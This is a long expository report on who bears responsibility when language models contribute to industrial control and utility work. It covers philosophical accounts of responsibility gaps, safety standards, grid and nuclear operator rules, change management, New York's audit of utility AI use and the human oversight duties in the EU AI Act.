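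2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control, because it states what the machine will do. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for its specified behaviour. The manufacturer answers for anything else.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation. Some of these machines also work too fast, or with too much information, for a person to supervise them.
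4. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be justly responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will improve, but could not have predicted this wait. He also lists the computer that controls a nuclear power plant among the machines that people can't supervise in real time. He believes society can't do without such machines, so it has to address the responsibility gap both morally and legally.

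### Control and foresight in a plant

Language models mostly don't fit his description of a machine that learns on the job. After the developer trains a model, its internal settings usually stay fixed until a new version replaces it. The model is still hard to predict, because its answers can vary and nobody can tell what it knows by inspecting those settings. The third step of the argument therefore still holds, but less strongly, and how much it matters depends on how the plant uses the model.

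The argument mostly fails in offline use. Matthias thought that programs that write other programs left their creator with code the creator could not check, but an engineer can read, test and reject generated PLC code before installing it. The model's unpredictability ends when the engineer accepts a particular program. Likewise, the engineer who received the heater's gain could have calculated the dead time at which the loop becomes unstable. Engineers can't test every condition in a program with more than a hundred signals, but this was already true of handwritten code. The control-room operator who inherits the program is in a worse position, because they had no say in it and may have no way to foresee its faults.

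When a model only advises, operators keep control in the sense that they can refuse its recommendations. Whether they can foresee the result of accepting one depends on the time and evidence they have. Matthias considered having an expert verify each answer, but rejected this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert were always there, he argued, nobody would need the machine. A control room does have an expert on shift, but part of his argument still applies. CAISO's agents go through a night's outage requests in minutes, and reviewers would save no time if they repeated all of that work, so they have to rely on some of it unchecked.

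The argument is strongest for direct control. When the greenhouse model turned on the fan, nobody had approved the command or could have predicted it. But people did control the decision to connect the model to the fan and let it issue commands.

### Is anything really missing?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Kiener (2025) also rejects the gap, arguing that responsibility is abundant because many people are responsible for the same harm. Kiener's view fits the heater well. The engineer accepted a number without asking what assumptions it was based on, the integrator didn't require a test at low flow, and the vendor sold a tool that returns gains without stating the assumptions behind them.

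Each of them can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and large organisations had it long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse, and that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. The definitions below are theirs, and the examples apply them to a public water utility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A pump floods a street, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
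| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | An engineer can't tell a colleague why the pump's controller has its present gain |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their actions to citizens | The utility can't explain the flood to residents because a supplier keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineer and the integrator each assume that the other tested the code |

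Matthias's argument is about the culpability gap. In offline use, the other three gaps seem more likely, and none of them requires a machine that learns. Plant staff can also address them, for instance by recording why they chose a gain and who must test it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't think explainable AI would be enough. An explanation given after an accident comes too late to prevent it. Blame doesn't always require an explanation either, since managers who knowingly put an unpredictable vehicle on a public road can be culpable even if nobody can explain why it crashed.

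Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges. When a bridge collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that technical experts should not settle it alone. This objection is weaker for generated PLC code, which engineers already know how to test, than for a tool that gives a new answer every night.

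Another answer to Matthias is that an organisation accepts responsibility when it chooses to deploy a model. He says this himself about ordinary machines, and the example of the managers of the unpredictable vehicle shows how it can apply to other machines. A utility that connects a model to a pump, knowing that the model sometimes invents data, cannot use the invented data as an excuse.

An argument summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds that the designers, engineers, data scientists and managers behind an AI system are not a group that others can hold accountable, because they share only their involvement with a machine. That may be true of a developer, a vendor and an integrator taken together, but it is much less convincing for a single utility, which has managers, a budget and a procedure for approving purchases. However, the utility needs to know what it is accepting,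 which is difficult when a vendor advertises higher quality without defining it. Even if the utility accepts responsibility as a whole, it has to decide which staff should check what.

According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, some responsibility gaps may be welcome when every option wrongs someone. For example, an operator who has to cut off one district to save the rest of the grid might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. Most errors in control work don't involve such choices. In the heater case, a better gain was available, and choosing it would have wronged nobody.

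### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the human operator.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the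 water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish argues that the attention to the operators obscured other people who had more control, including the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. She doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. Her evidence shows where public blame went after a few famous accidents, but not how often this happens. The accident involved no learning machine,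 which supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that such problems don't depend on one.

An approval button could easily put a control-room operator in the same position. Suppose a model recommends opening a breaker, the operator has two minutes to decide, and the screen doesn't show that one of the readings is an hour old. The log will record that the operator approved the action, but probably not who decided that two minutes was enough or who left the age of the reading off the screen.

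### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people must keep control but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or options to influence the process and may only be pressing a button when a light goes on.

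They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci specify that this person must understand what the system can and can't do, be aware that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and be able to fulfill that role.

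Control engineers use the word "control" in a different sense. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineering theories focus on the causal relation between a controller and the thing it controls. The greenhouse model had that kind of control over the temperature. It could also follow plain-language instructions, which helps with tracking, but its mistaken fan command didn't fit the facts.

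Tracing can fail even when the paperwork is complete. If an engineer approves a gain without knowing what dead time it assumes, the signature leads back to someone who doesn't understand the gain's limits and could not have properly answered for it. But an ordinary control loop can meet both conditions while running unsupervised all night, provided that its engineers understood it and the process stays within the range they planned for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow something similar for a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with predictable traffic.

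The conditions are harder to apply than a phase margin because they give no numerical threshold for sufficient understanding and no rule for whose reasons should take priority when a utility's finance department wants lower costs and its operators want more reserve capacity. They are most useful as questions to ask before deployment, when a plant can still change the screen, the time limit or the training.

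### From gaps to written requirements

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for turning responsibility gaps into requirements for human oversight. The analyst first rates the software as high or low on how often people can intervene and on how much of its reasoning they can see. The analyst then describes each person's authority and way of working with the software, which usually identifies the person as an operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer or auditor. A table lists a potential gap for every combination of software class and role, and the analyst uses an established requirements method to write measures against the gaps that apply.

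Their example is an assistant that reviews contracts in a law firm. It works largely by itself and its reasoning is hard to follow, yet a paralegal has to approve its revisions. The researchers call this an accountability gap. They require the assistant to show its sources, its confidence and a short summary of its reasoning, and the paralegal to verify the evidence before approving anything. The assistant must also keep detailed logs, which a senior lawyer audits from time to time.

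CAISO's outage tool would probably count as software whose reasoning is visible but which people review only afterwards. For reviewers of such software, the table lists a credibility gap, which means they rely on evidence from the model that may be partial or unreliable. A suitable requirement would be that the tool list the requests and procedures it did not search.

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 participants, 17 of them students, on two invented hospital systems. Each participant analysed one system with an ordinary requirements method and the other with the new one. Two experts rated the resulting requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

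| Quality | Ordinary method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Visible links between gaps and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new method took about a minute and a half longer on average. It made the requirements more orderly, but the score for completeness barely changed, which suggests that the method didn't help participants find many needs they would otherwise have missed. All participants used the ordinary method first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The study didn't test whether the requirements would help anyone catch an error, and the researchers have not tried the method in an industrial project.

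The table lists a gap for all 20 combinations, so a plant can't use it to judge which gaps are serious or whether an arrangement is already good enough. The method also leaves out how organisations behave after an accident. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may shift liability for AI errors to its designated reviewers even when the documentation is transparent. A requirement that a named engineer "shall verify" every generated program could shift liability in this way if the engineer has only ten minutes to check each one.

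## Who answers for a model's contribution under engineering and operating rules?

Engineering and operating rules mostly don't mention AI. They give duties to people and companies, so a person who seals, approves or acts on a model's contribution becomes responsible for it. Engineers already answer for work they didn't do themselves. For example, a senior engineer signs drawings that a trainee prepared, and a plant manager approves changes that someone else designed.

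### Responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who seal their plans and specifications to declare that they were in responsible charge of the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the society's definition, under which an engineer in responsible charge takes an active part from conception to completion and either makes the engineering decisions personally or supervises the people who make them. Someone who only reviews documents after others have finished them does not qualify.

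The opinion concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor had checked the engineer's reports but had just retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer used unfamiliar AI software to draft both. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched it for copied phrases, but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client then found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

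The board judged the report partly ethical because the engineer knew the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. The engineer acted unethically by sealing and delivering the designs without having kept responsible charge, though using AI for them was not unethical in itself.

The opinion is less clear on disclosure. In its discussion, it argues that the AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but it concludes that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. It adds that engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. An integrator could cite the conclusion to justify never telling a utility that a model wrote its code.

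The board compares AI to an engineering intern. It says the engineer should first set guidelines and constraints, then challenge the AI's output and accept it only after understanding it. This works well for the heater, where an engineer could state the longest dead time and the smallest acceptable phase margin before asking for a gain, then calculate whether the proposed gain keeps that margin at that dead time.

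It works less well for a largely independent tool such as Siemens's engineering agent. An engineer who sees only the finished program is doing something close to the after-the-fact review that the definition excludes. The engineer could probably stay in responsible charge by deciding the sequence, interlocks and acceptance tests beforehand and leaving only the coding to the agent. The opinion does not cover such independent tools.

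NSPE is a membership society whose opinions do not bind the state boards. Responsible charge also does not cover all control work, because most states exempt from licensing at least some engineers who work on their employer's products or equipment. Much PLC code therefore never carries an engineer's seal. The duty to check that code comes from company procedures, contracts and, for protective systems, safety standards.

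Other engineering bodies have taken similar positions. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, which issues licences, called AI software a tool in a 2024 advisory and noted that its laws and rules do not directly ban it. The *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) from ACEC, the association of US engineering companies, warn that AI can invent facts and sources, and they recommend human review. They leave each firm to decide whether to have a formal AI policy.

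The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for people who work on control systems, instead wrote a briefing for regulators on critical infrastructure. The briefing separates generative AI from classical machine learning and proposes "bright-line criteria" for their use. It is closer to control work than a groundwater report is, but it has no authority over anyone's licence.

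### Duties over the safety life cycle

Engineers who build a safety instrumented system work under stricter rules. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both cover a system's whole life cycle. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide which protective functions the plant needs and how reliable each must be, then design, install and test those functions. The standards also cover operation, maintenance, modification and removal.

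Four safety integrity levels specify how reliable a safety function must be. For a function that rarely has to act, the average probability of failure each time the plant needs it must be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at level 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 at level 3.

The organisations involved must name who is responsible for each phase and show that those people are competent. Competence depends on the job, so an engineer who has programmed packaging machines for ten years may not know enough about boilers to specify a fuel shut-off. Typically, the manufacturer of a safety PLC answers for its hardware and built-in software, the integrator answers for the program it writes, and the asset owner remains responsible for safe operation.

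Someone independent also has to assess whether the system achieves the required safety. Under IEC 61508, the assessor must be more independent at higher integrity levels, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4. IEC 61511 requires at least one senior, competent assessor from outside the project's design team, and an assessment before the hazards are present, for example before fuel enters a new boiler. A second language model that reviews the first one's code may find mistakes, but it cannot replace the assessor, because the standards assign the judgement to people and organisations who can be asked to defend it.

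The heater's PI loop is ordinary control, so it falls largely outside these requirements. A separate switch that cuts the power when the water gets too hot would fall within them. If the loop swings out of control, the switch will act more often than engineers may have assumed in the hazard analysis. Under IEC 61511, they may not assume in that analysis that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build it to the safety standard.

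### Is a code-writing model a safety tool?

Safety engineers already use software whose mistakes could end up in the product, such as compilers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls these programs offline support tools, meaning they help with development but cannot directly influence the safety system while it runs. It sorts them into three classes, and the last column below applies the class definitions to language models, which that edition does not mention.

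| Class | Possible effect on the safety software | Conventional example | Comparable use of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the executable code or its data | Text editor | Summarising an old manual |
| T2 | Can miss a fault in the software but cannot introduce one | Static analyser, which checks code without running it | Drafting test cases |
| T3 | Contributes to the executable code or its data, directly or indirectly | Compiler | Writing PLC code or proposing a setting |

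A model that writes code for a safety PLC seems to belong in T3, even if an engineer edits the code before compiling it, because the definition includes indirect contributions. The definition also includes data, so a model that proposes only the temperature at which the switch acts would count as well.

A T3 tool needs documentation that defines what it does and how engineers may use it. The project team must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the software. The team also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented, either from successful use in similar applications or from validation tests. When the tool changes, the team must qualify the new version.

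A compiler can meet these demands because the programming language's definition determines what a given program should do. No such definition determines which program a language model should write in response to a request, the model's answers vary, and a cloud provider may replace the model halfway through the project. The models' results on the PLCWorld benchmark give a safety engineer little evidence to use in a justification.

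IEC 61508 also allows T3 tools that lack such evidence, provided the team has effective measures to control failures in the safety system that result from the tool's faults. For a language model, this means treating every program as an unverified draft and basing the justification on reviews and tests of that particular program. Engineers can do this, but it takes up much of the time that the model saved.

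Engineers have to rely on checking a model's output whether they treat the model as a compiler or as a junior colleague. It could be seen as more like a colleague, since an engineer reads its code and decides what to keep, and colleagues aren't validated with test suites. But the standard requires a colleague to be competent and their work to be verified, and a model has no qualifications or plant experience as evidence of competence.

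The checks also need some independence from the model. If the same model writes a program and its tests, it acts as both a T3 and a T2 tool, and one misunderstanding can affect the program and the tests, as with the gripper program that passed Agents4PLC's verification.

Standards bodies have started to address AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, distinguishes AI that runs inside a safety system from AI that engineers use only during development, including as an offline support tool. Like all technical reports, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements, guidance and examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. Until a project can apply such a specification, the 2010 tool classes are a reasonable basis for deciding how to treat generated code.

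### Who may command the grid?

Once a plant or grid is running, the authority to act belongs to people on shift. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid to staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education.

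NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time, so a model can't hold the position. The glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state or setting of part of the grid, and it excludes discussions of options. A model's recommendation to open a breaker seems to be part of such a discussion. It becomes an instruction when a certified operator gives the order, and the log then shows the operator's decision.

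Much of the grid's equipment already operates without an operator's approval. Protective relays open breakers within a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds. Engineers choose and test the rules for this equipment in advance. The certification standard alone does not settle whether a utility could also let a model issue commands without approval, but the utility would have trouble specifying and testing the model's behaviour the way engineers specify and test a relay's.

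Companies can also agree on limits beforehand. Emerald AI sells software that reduces a data centre's electricity use when a utility asks. Its head of product told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. The utility specifies the largest reduction, the minimum notice and the maximum duration, while the data centre sets limits that protect its critical work. Both companies can then identify who agreed to the limits under which the software acted.

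If a model's advice leads to a breach of a reliability standard, the company faces the penalty. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an AI-driven decision creates the same exposure as a human one. It probably creates no less, because the company has the duty to comply in both cases. Under NERC's sanction guidelines, the penalty depends partly on whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with the investigation. A utility that can show how its staff supervised the model may therefore face a smaller penalty for the same mistake than one that can't.

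NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but white papers do not create compliance duties. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge in research and new products while the power system is becoming more complex. NERC has also joined SAFERai.power, an initiative led by the research institute EPRI to assess AI tools before utilities use them in operations.

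T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists more than 25 founding members, including Microsoft, PJM, Duke Energy and several other utilities. The initiative plans to describe failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and to sort uses into tiers. It will also produce templates for technology providers and utilities to each document a system's risks. That could help with the problem of many hands, since a utility would no longer have to guess what the vendor had tested. But the templates are voluntary, and joining the initiative does not show that NERC accepts any particular tool.

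### Who may operate a reactor?

US nuclear rules state more directly who may operate the equipment. Under section 50.54 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators, senior operators, and trainees under a licensed operator's direction manipulate a reactor's controls. "Controls" here means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Staff may use other equipment that could affect power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

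To get a licence, operators must pass a written exam and an operating test for a particular plant. The licence lasts six years, and they have to keep requalifying to hold it. An operator who follows a model's mistaken advice risks losing it, while the model's developer has no equivalent licence.

The rules allow some automation, such as shutting down a reactor when measurements pass set limits. An owner that wanted a model to adjust reactor power would still need a licensed operator at the controls and would have to justify the design under the plant's licence. Some of these rules may change, since the US president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations in May 2025, and designers of small reactors have long argued for smaller crews.

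The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission also certifies certain control-room staff. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires site licence holders to appoint suitably qualified and experienced people for work that affects safety, including duly authorised persons to control or supervise operations. All three systems require the plant to name a person who has authority over an action before anyone takes it.

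In September 2024, the three regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It starts from existing nuclear safety principles and discusses how to design the system around an AI model, keep people effective and manage the model throughout its life. How much scrutiny a use needs depends on what would happen if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. The paper offers considerations for developers and does not replace any country's requirements.

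The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 likewise separates uses by who makes the decision. Its levels range from AI that assists a human decision-maker, at the lowest, to AI that decides without human intervention, at the highest. This scale helps a regulator see how much authority a proposal would transfer, but it is of little help with offline use, where a person decides only once, when installing the program.

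### Management of change

During maintenance, the most important signature is usually on a change form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety rule requires US chemical plants that hold large amounts of hazardous substances to have a written procedure for changes to equipment, technology and operating procedures. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, whether operating procedures need changing, and who must authorise it. The plant must also inform and train workers whose jobs the change affects before the changed process starts up.

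OSHA lets each plant choose the names of the roles. In a typical procedure, an originator describes the problem and proposes the change, one or more reviewers from relevant departments examine it, and an approver with authority over the equipment decides whether to accept it. The approver should not be the originator, because people easily overlook gaps in their own reasoning.

A model's proposal normally comes before the change request is written. For example, the originator asks a model why a pump keeps tripping and copies the code change it suggests into the request. From that point, the originator answers for the change. The originator needs to state what the code should do, which measurements support the diagnosis, and what happens if the diagnosis is wrong. "The model recommended it" is not a technical basis, because it gives the reviewer nothing to check.

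A model could also fill in the rest of the form, including the change's effect on safety. This is risky because the questions are meant to make somebody think about the change, and a fluent answer can pass review even if nobody has thought about it.

Many plants let engineers or technicians adjust controller gains within certain limits without filing a form or going through a full review, because tuning is routine and easy to reverse. This exemption makes sense when a technician changes a gain slightly and watches the response. But if a model proposes new gains for two hundred loops overnight, the same exemption could let two hundred unreviewed changes into the plant.

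The model can also change. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without affecting the configuration baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards. The utility's change procedure might then never detect the update. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting services, but its point is sound for models that run on a vendor's computers. Such an update doesn't affect code already installed in a PLC, but it may leave operators using a control-room assistant that differs from the one the plant approved.

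Mondaq raises the same difficulty from the legal side. Systems with access to the grid's protected computers must meet rules on access, change management and vulnerability assessment. These rules may be hard to meet when a vendor updates its model often. A utility could require the vendor by contract to keep the same model version, and treat each replacement as a new change.

Changes to nuclear plants also go through a licensing check. Under section 50.59 of the US NRC's rules, the owner evaluates whether a change needs the NRC's approval first. British site licences require owners to classify modifications by their importance to safety. In both countries, an engineer who submits a model's proposal still has to defend how the change was classified.

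### New York's audit

State regulators often don't know whether utilities follow any such procedure for AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes it as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. According to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026), utilities must report twice a year and file their first reports within 60 days, which puts the first deadline in mid-November.

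The order requires a complete inventory of AI uses, along with each utility's policies, procedures and protocols. According to Utility Dive, the commission plans to judge these for "adequacy and robustness" against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its main finding so far is that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities is unclear, and it has not yet judged how well any utility governs AI. It also lists risks to the safety and reliability of infrastructure, including invented information, configuration errors and cyberattacks.

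Most known uses do not involve control equipment. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections, mapping and the search for failing equipment. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. Neither description mentions controller settings or PLC code.

That does not prove there are no such uses. The order defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This would include a language model that recommends a controller gain. But if an integrator's engineer uses a chatbot and delivers ordinary PLC code, the utility may have nothing to enter in its inventory. The commission would learn more if utilities had to ask their contractors about their use of AI.

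Utilities' assurances about accountability can be vague. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, plans to use AI agents for multistep processes. Its chief financial officer said accountability and risk management would stay with human operators, but the utility declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it intends to automate. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which operator would answer for each process.

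Other states are asking similar questions. Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for an inquiry in their state. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they are asking about the level of human oversight for each system and about outside vendors. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. New York's commission may be the first, since it says its reports will help it decide which rules it needs.

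### Who signs for the heater's new gain?

Suppose the heater from the earlier example has run safely with Kc = 1.5. The process engineer wants the heater to respond faster, asks a language model for a new value, and gets 2.4. If the plant requires a full review, roughly the following people would handle the change, though companies divide the roles differently.

| Person | What the signature covers |
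|---|---|
| Process engineer (originator) | The reason for the change, the proposed gain and its technical basis |
| Control engineer (technical reviewer) | The loop stays stable over the whole range of flows |
| Shift supervisor (operations reviewer) | Operators know about the change, and it suits their procedures |
| Engineering manager (approver) | The reviews are complete, and the plant accepts the remaining risk |
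| Technician | The controller contains the approved gain, and the record contains the old one |
| Control-room operator | The change may go ahead now, and the operator knows how to restore 1.5 |

The model does not sign anything, so a number it produces becomes the process engineer's proposal at the first step. Everyone involved after that may assume the engineer calculated it.

A professional engineer might not seal anything, since the plant is adjusting its own equipment. If the plant had hired an engineering firm to design the loop, the firm's engineer might have to seal the design and would then need to have been in responsible charge of the gain. If someone also wanted to raise the temperature at which the separate switch cuts the heater's power, IEC 61511 would require an analysis of the effect on safety and authorisation before the change.

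When the temperature starts to swing at night, the process engineer answers for proposing a gain without a sufficient basis. The control engineer answers for approving it without checking it at low flow, where the loop becomes unstable. The manager has to explain why the form did not require that check. The technician and the operator did what they signed for, and blaming the operator for the swing would make them the moral crumple zone. Liability law and, in the EU, the AI Act determine whether anyone must also pay compensation or a fine.

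Most change forms probably have no line for a model's contribution. A plant could add one that records the model's name and version and the information in the prompt. In this case, the entry would have shown a dead time of 10 seconds, and a control engineer who knew the night flow could have stopped the change at the second signature.

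## What do AI and liability laws say about who must oversee and who pays?

The signatures on a change form determine who is responsible inside the plant. If the heater's temperature swings scald someone, AI regulation and liability law also matter. AI regulation sets companies' duties in advance, and an authority can fine a company that neglects them even if no harm follows. Liability law determines who must compensate whom once someone is harmed.

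The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most detailed AI law that affects control systems. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These duties were due to cover AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation's preamble gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

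The duties do not apply to systems already in service in December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

### When AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that providers intend as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and ordinary buildings are not on the list, but AI used there can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The Omnibus leaves the detailed requirements for AI in machinery to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to high-risk AI by August 2028.

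A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The Omnibus adds that AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that adjusts pumps to save electricity would therefore not be a safety component if its failure could only raise the electricity bill, but it would be one if its failure could burst a water main and injure someone.

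The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May and were still a draft in September. They will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft also requires that a government has designated the deployer a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. The same shut-off system could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one nearby.

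The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for each service.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor; prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
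| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; anomaly detection for an operator to check |

The two entries on anomaly detection are hard to reconcile because in both, software flags odd patterns and a person decides what to do. A European version of CAISO's outage-review tool could fit either description. The Commission excludes outage warnings partly because the operator makes the decision and a false alarm does not itself cause an outage. That reasoning omits missed alarms, and it fits poorly with the principle elsewhere in the draft, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A provider of control-room advice would be taking a risk by relying on the exclusion.

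It is also unclear whether a model that directly controls infrastructure counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. *Recital 55*, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission compares one of its examples, software that spots overweight loads on weak bridges, to an emergency button. Read literally, the recital would cover a model that monitors a waterworks' pumps but not one that runs them, since the pumps could not work without it. But under the Act's own definition of a safety component, it is enough that a wrong pump command can endanger people. That definition is in an article, which a recital cannot override, so a court would probably treat the model that runs the pumps as high-risk. This is an inference, because none of the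 Commission's examples covers such a model.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system need to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

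Human oversight takes more than an approval button. An operator who has two minutes to approve opening a breaker, on a screen that doesn't show how old a reading is, can refuse the recommendation but can't interpret it correctly. Stopping the model safely also takes some engineering. If the model runs a pump, switching it off leaves the pump without a controller, so an ordinary PID loop or a person has to be ready to take over.

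The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. A human on the loop, who watches and can intervene, may be enough if the oversight measures suit the system's risk and autonomy. The article doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum rate of missed errors, so a provider has to justify its own figures.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is usually the asset owner. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system seems to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is short for control work, because a bad setting can go unnoticed for two winters until the conditions that expose it occur.

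When an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it to the authorities within two days of learning of it. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How a utility or integrator becomes the provider

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. It has most of the duties. These include risk assessment, detailed technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and registration, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), which warns that the documents are harder to compile after development.

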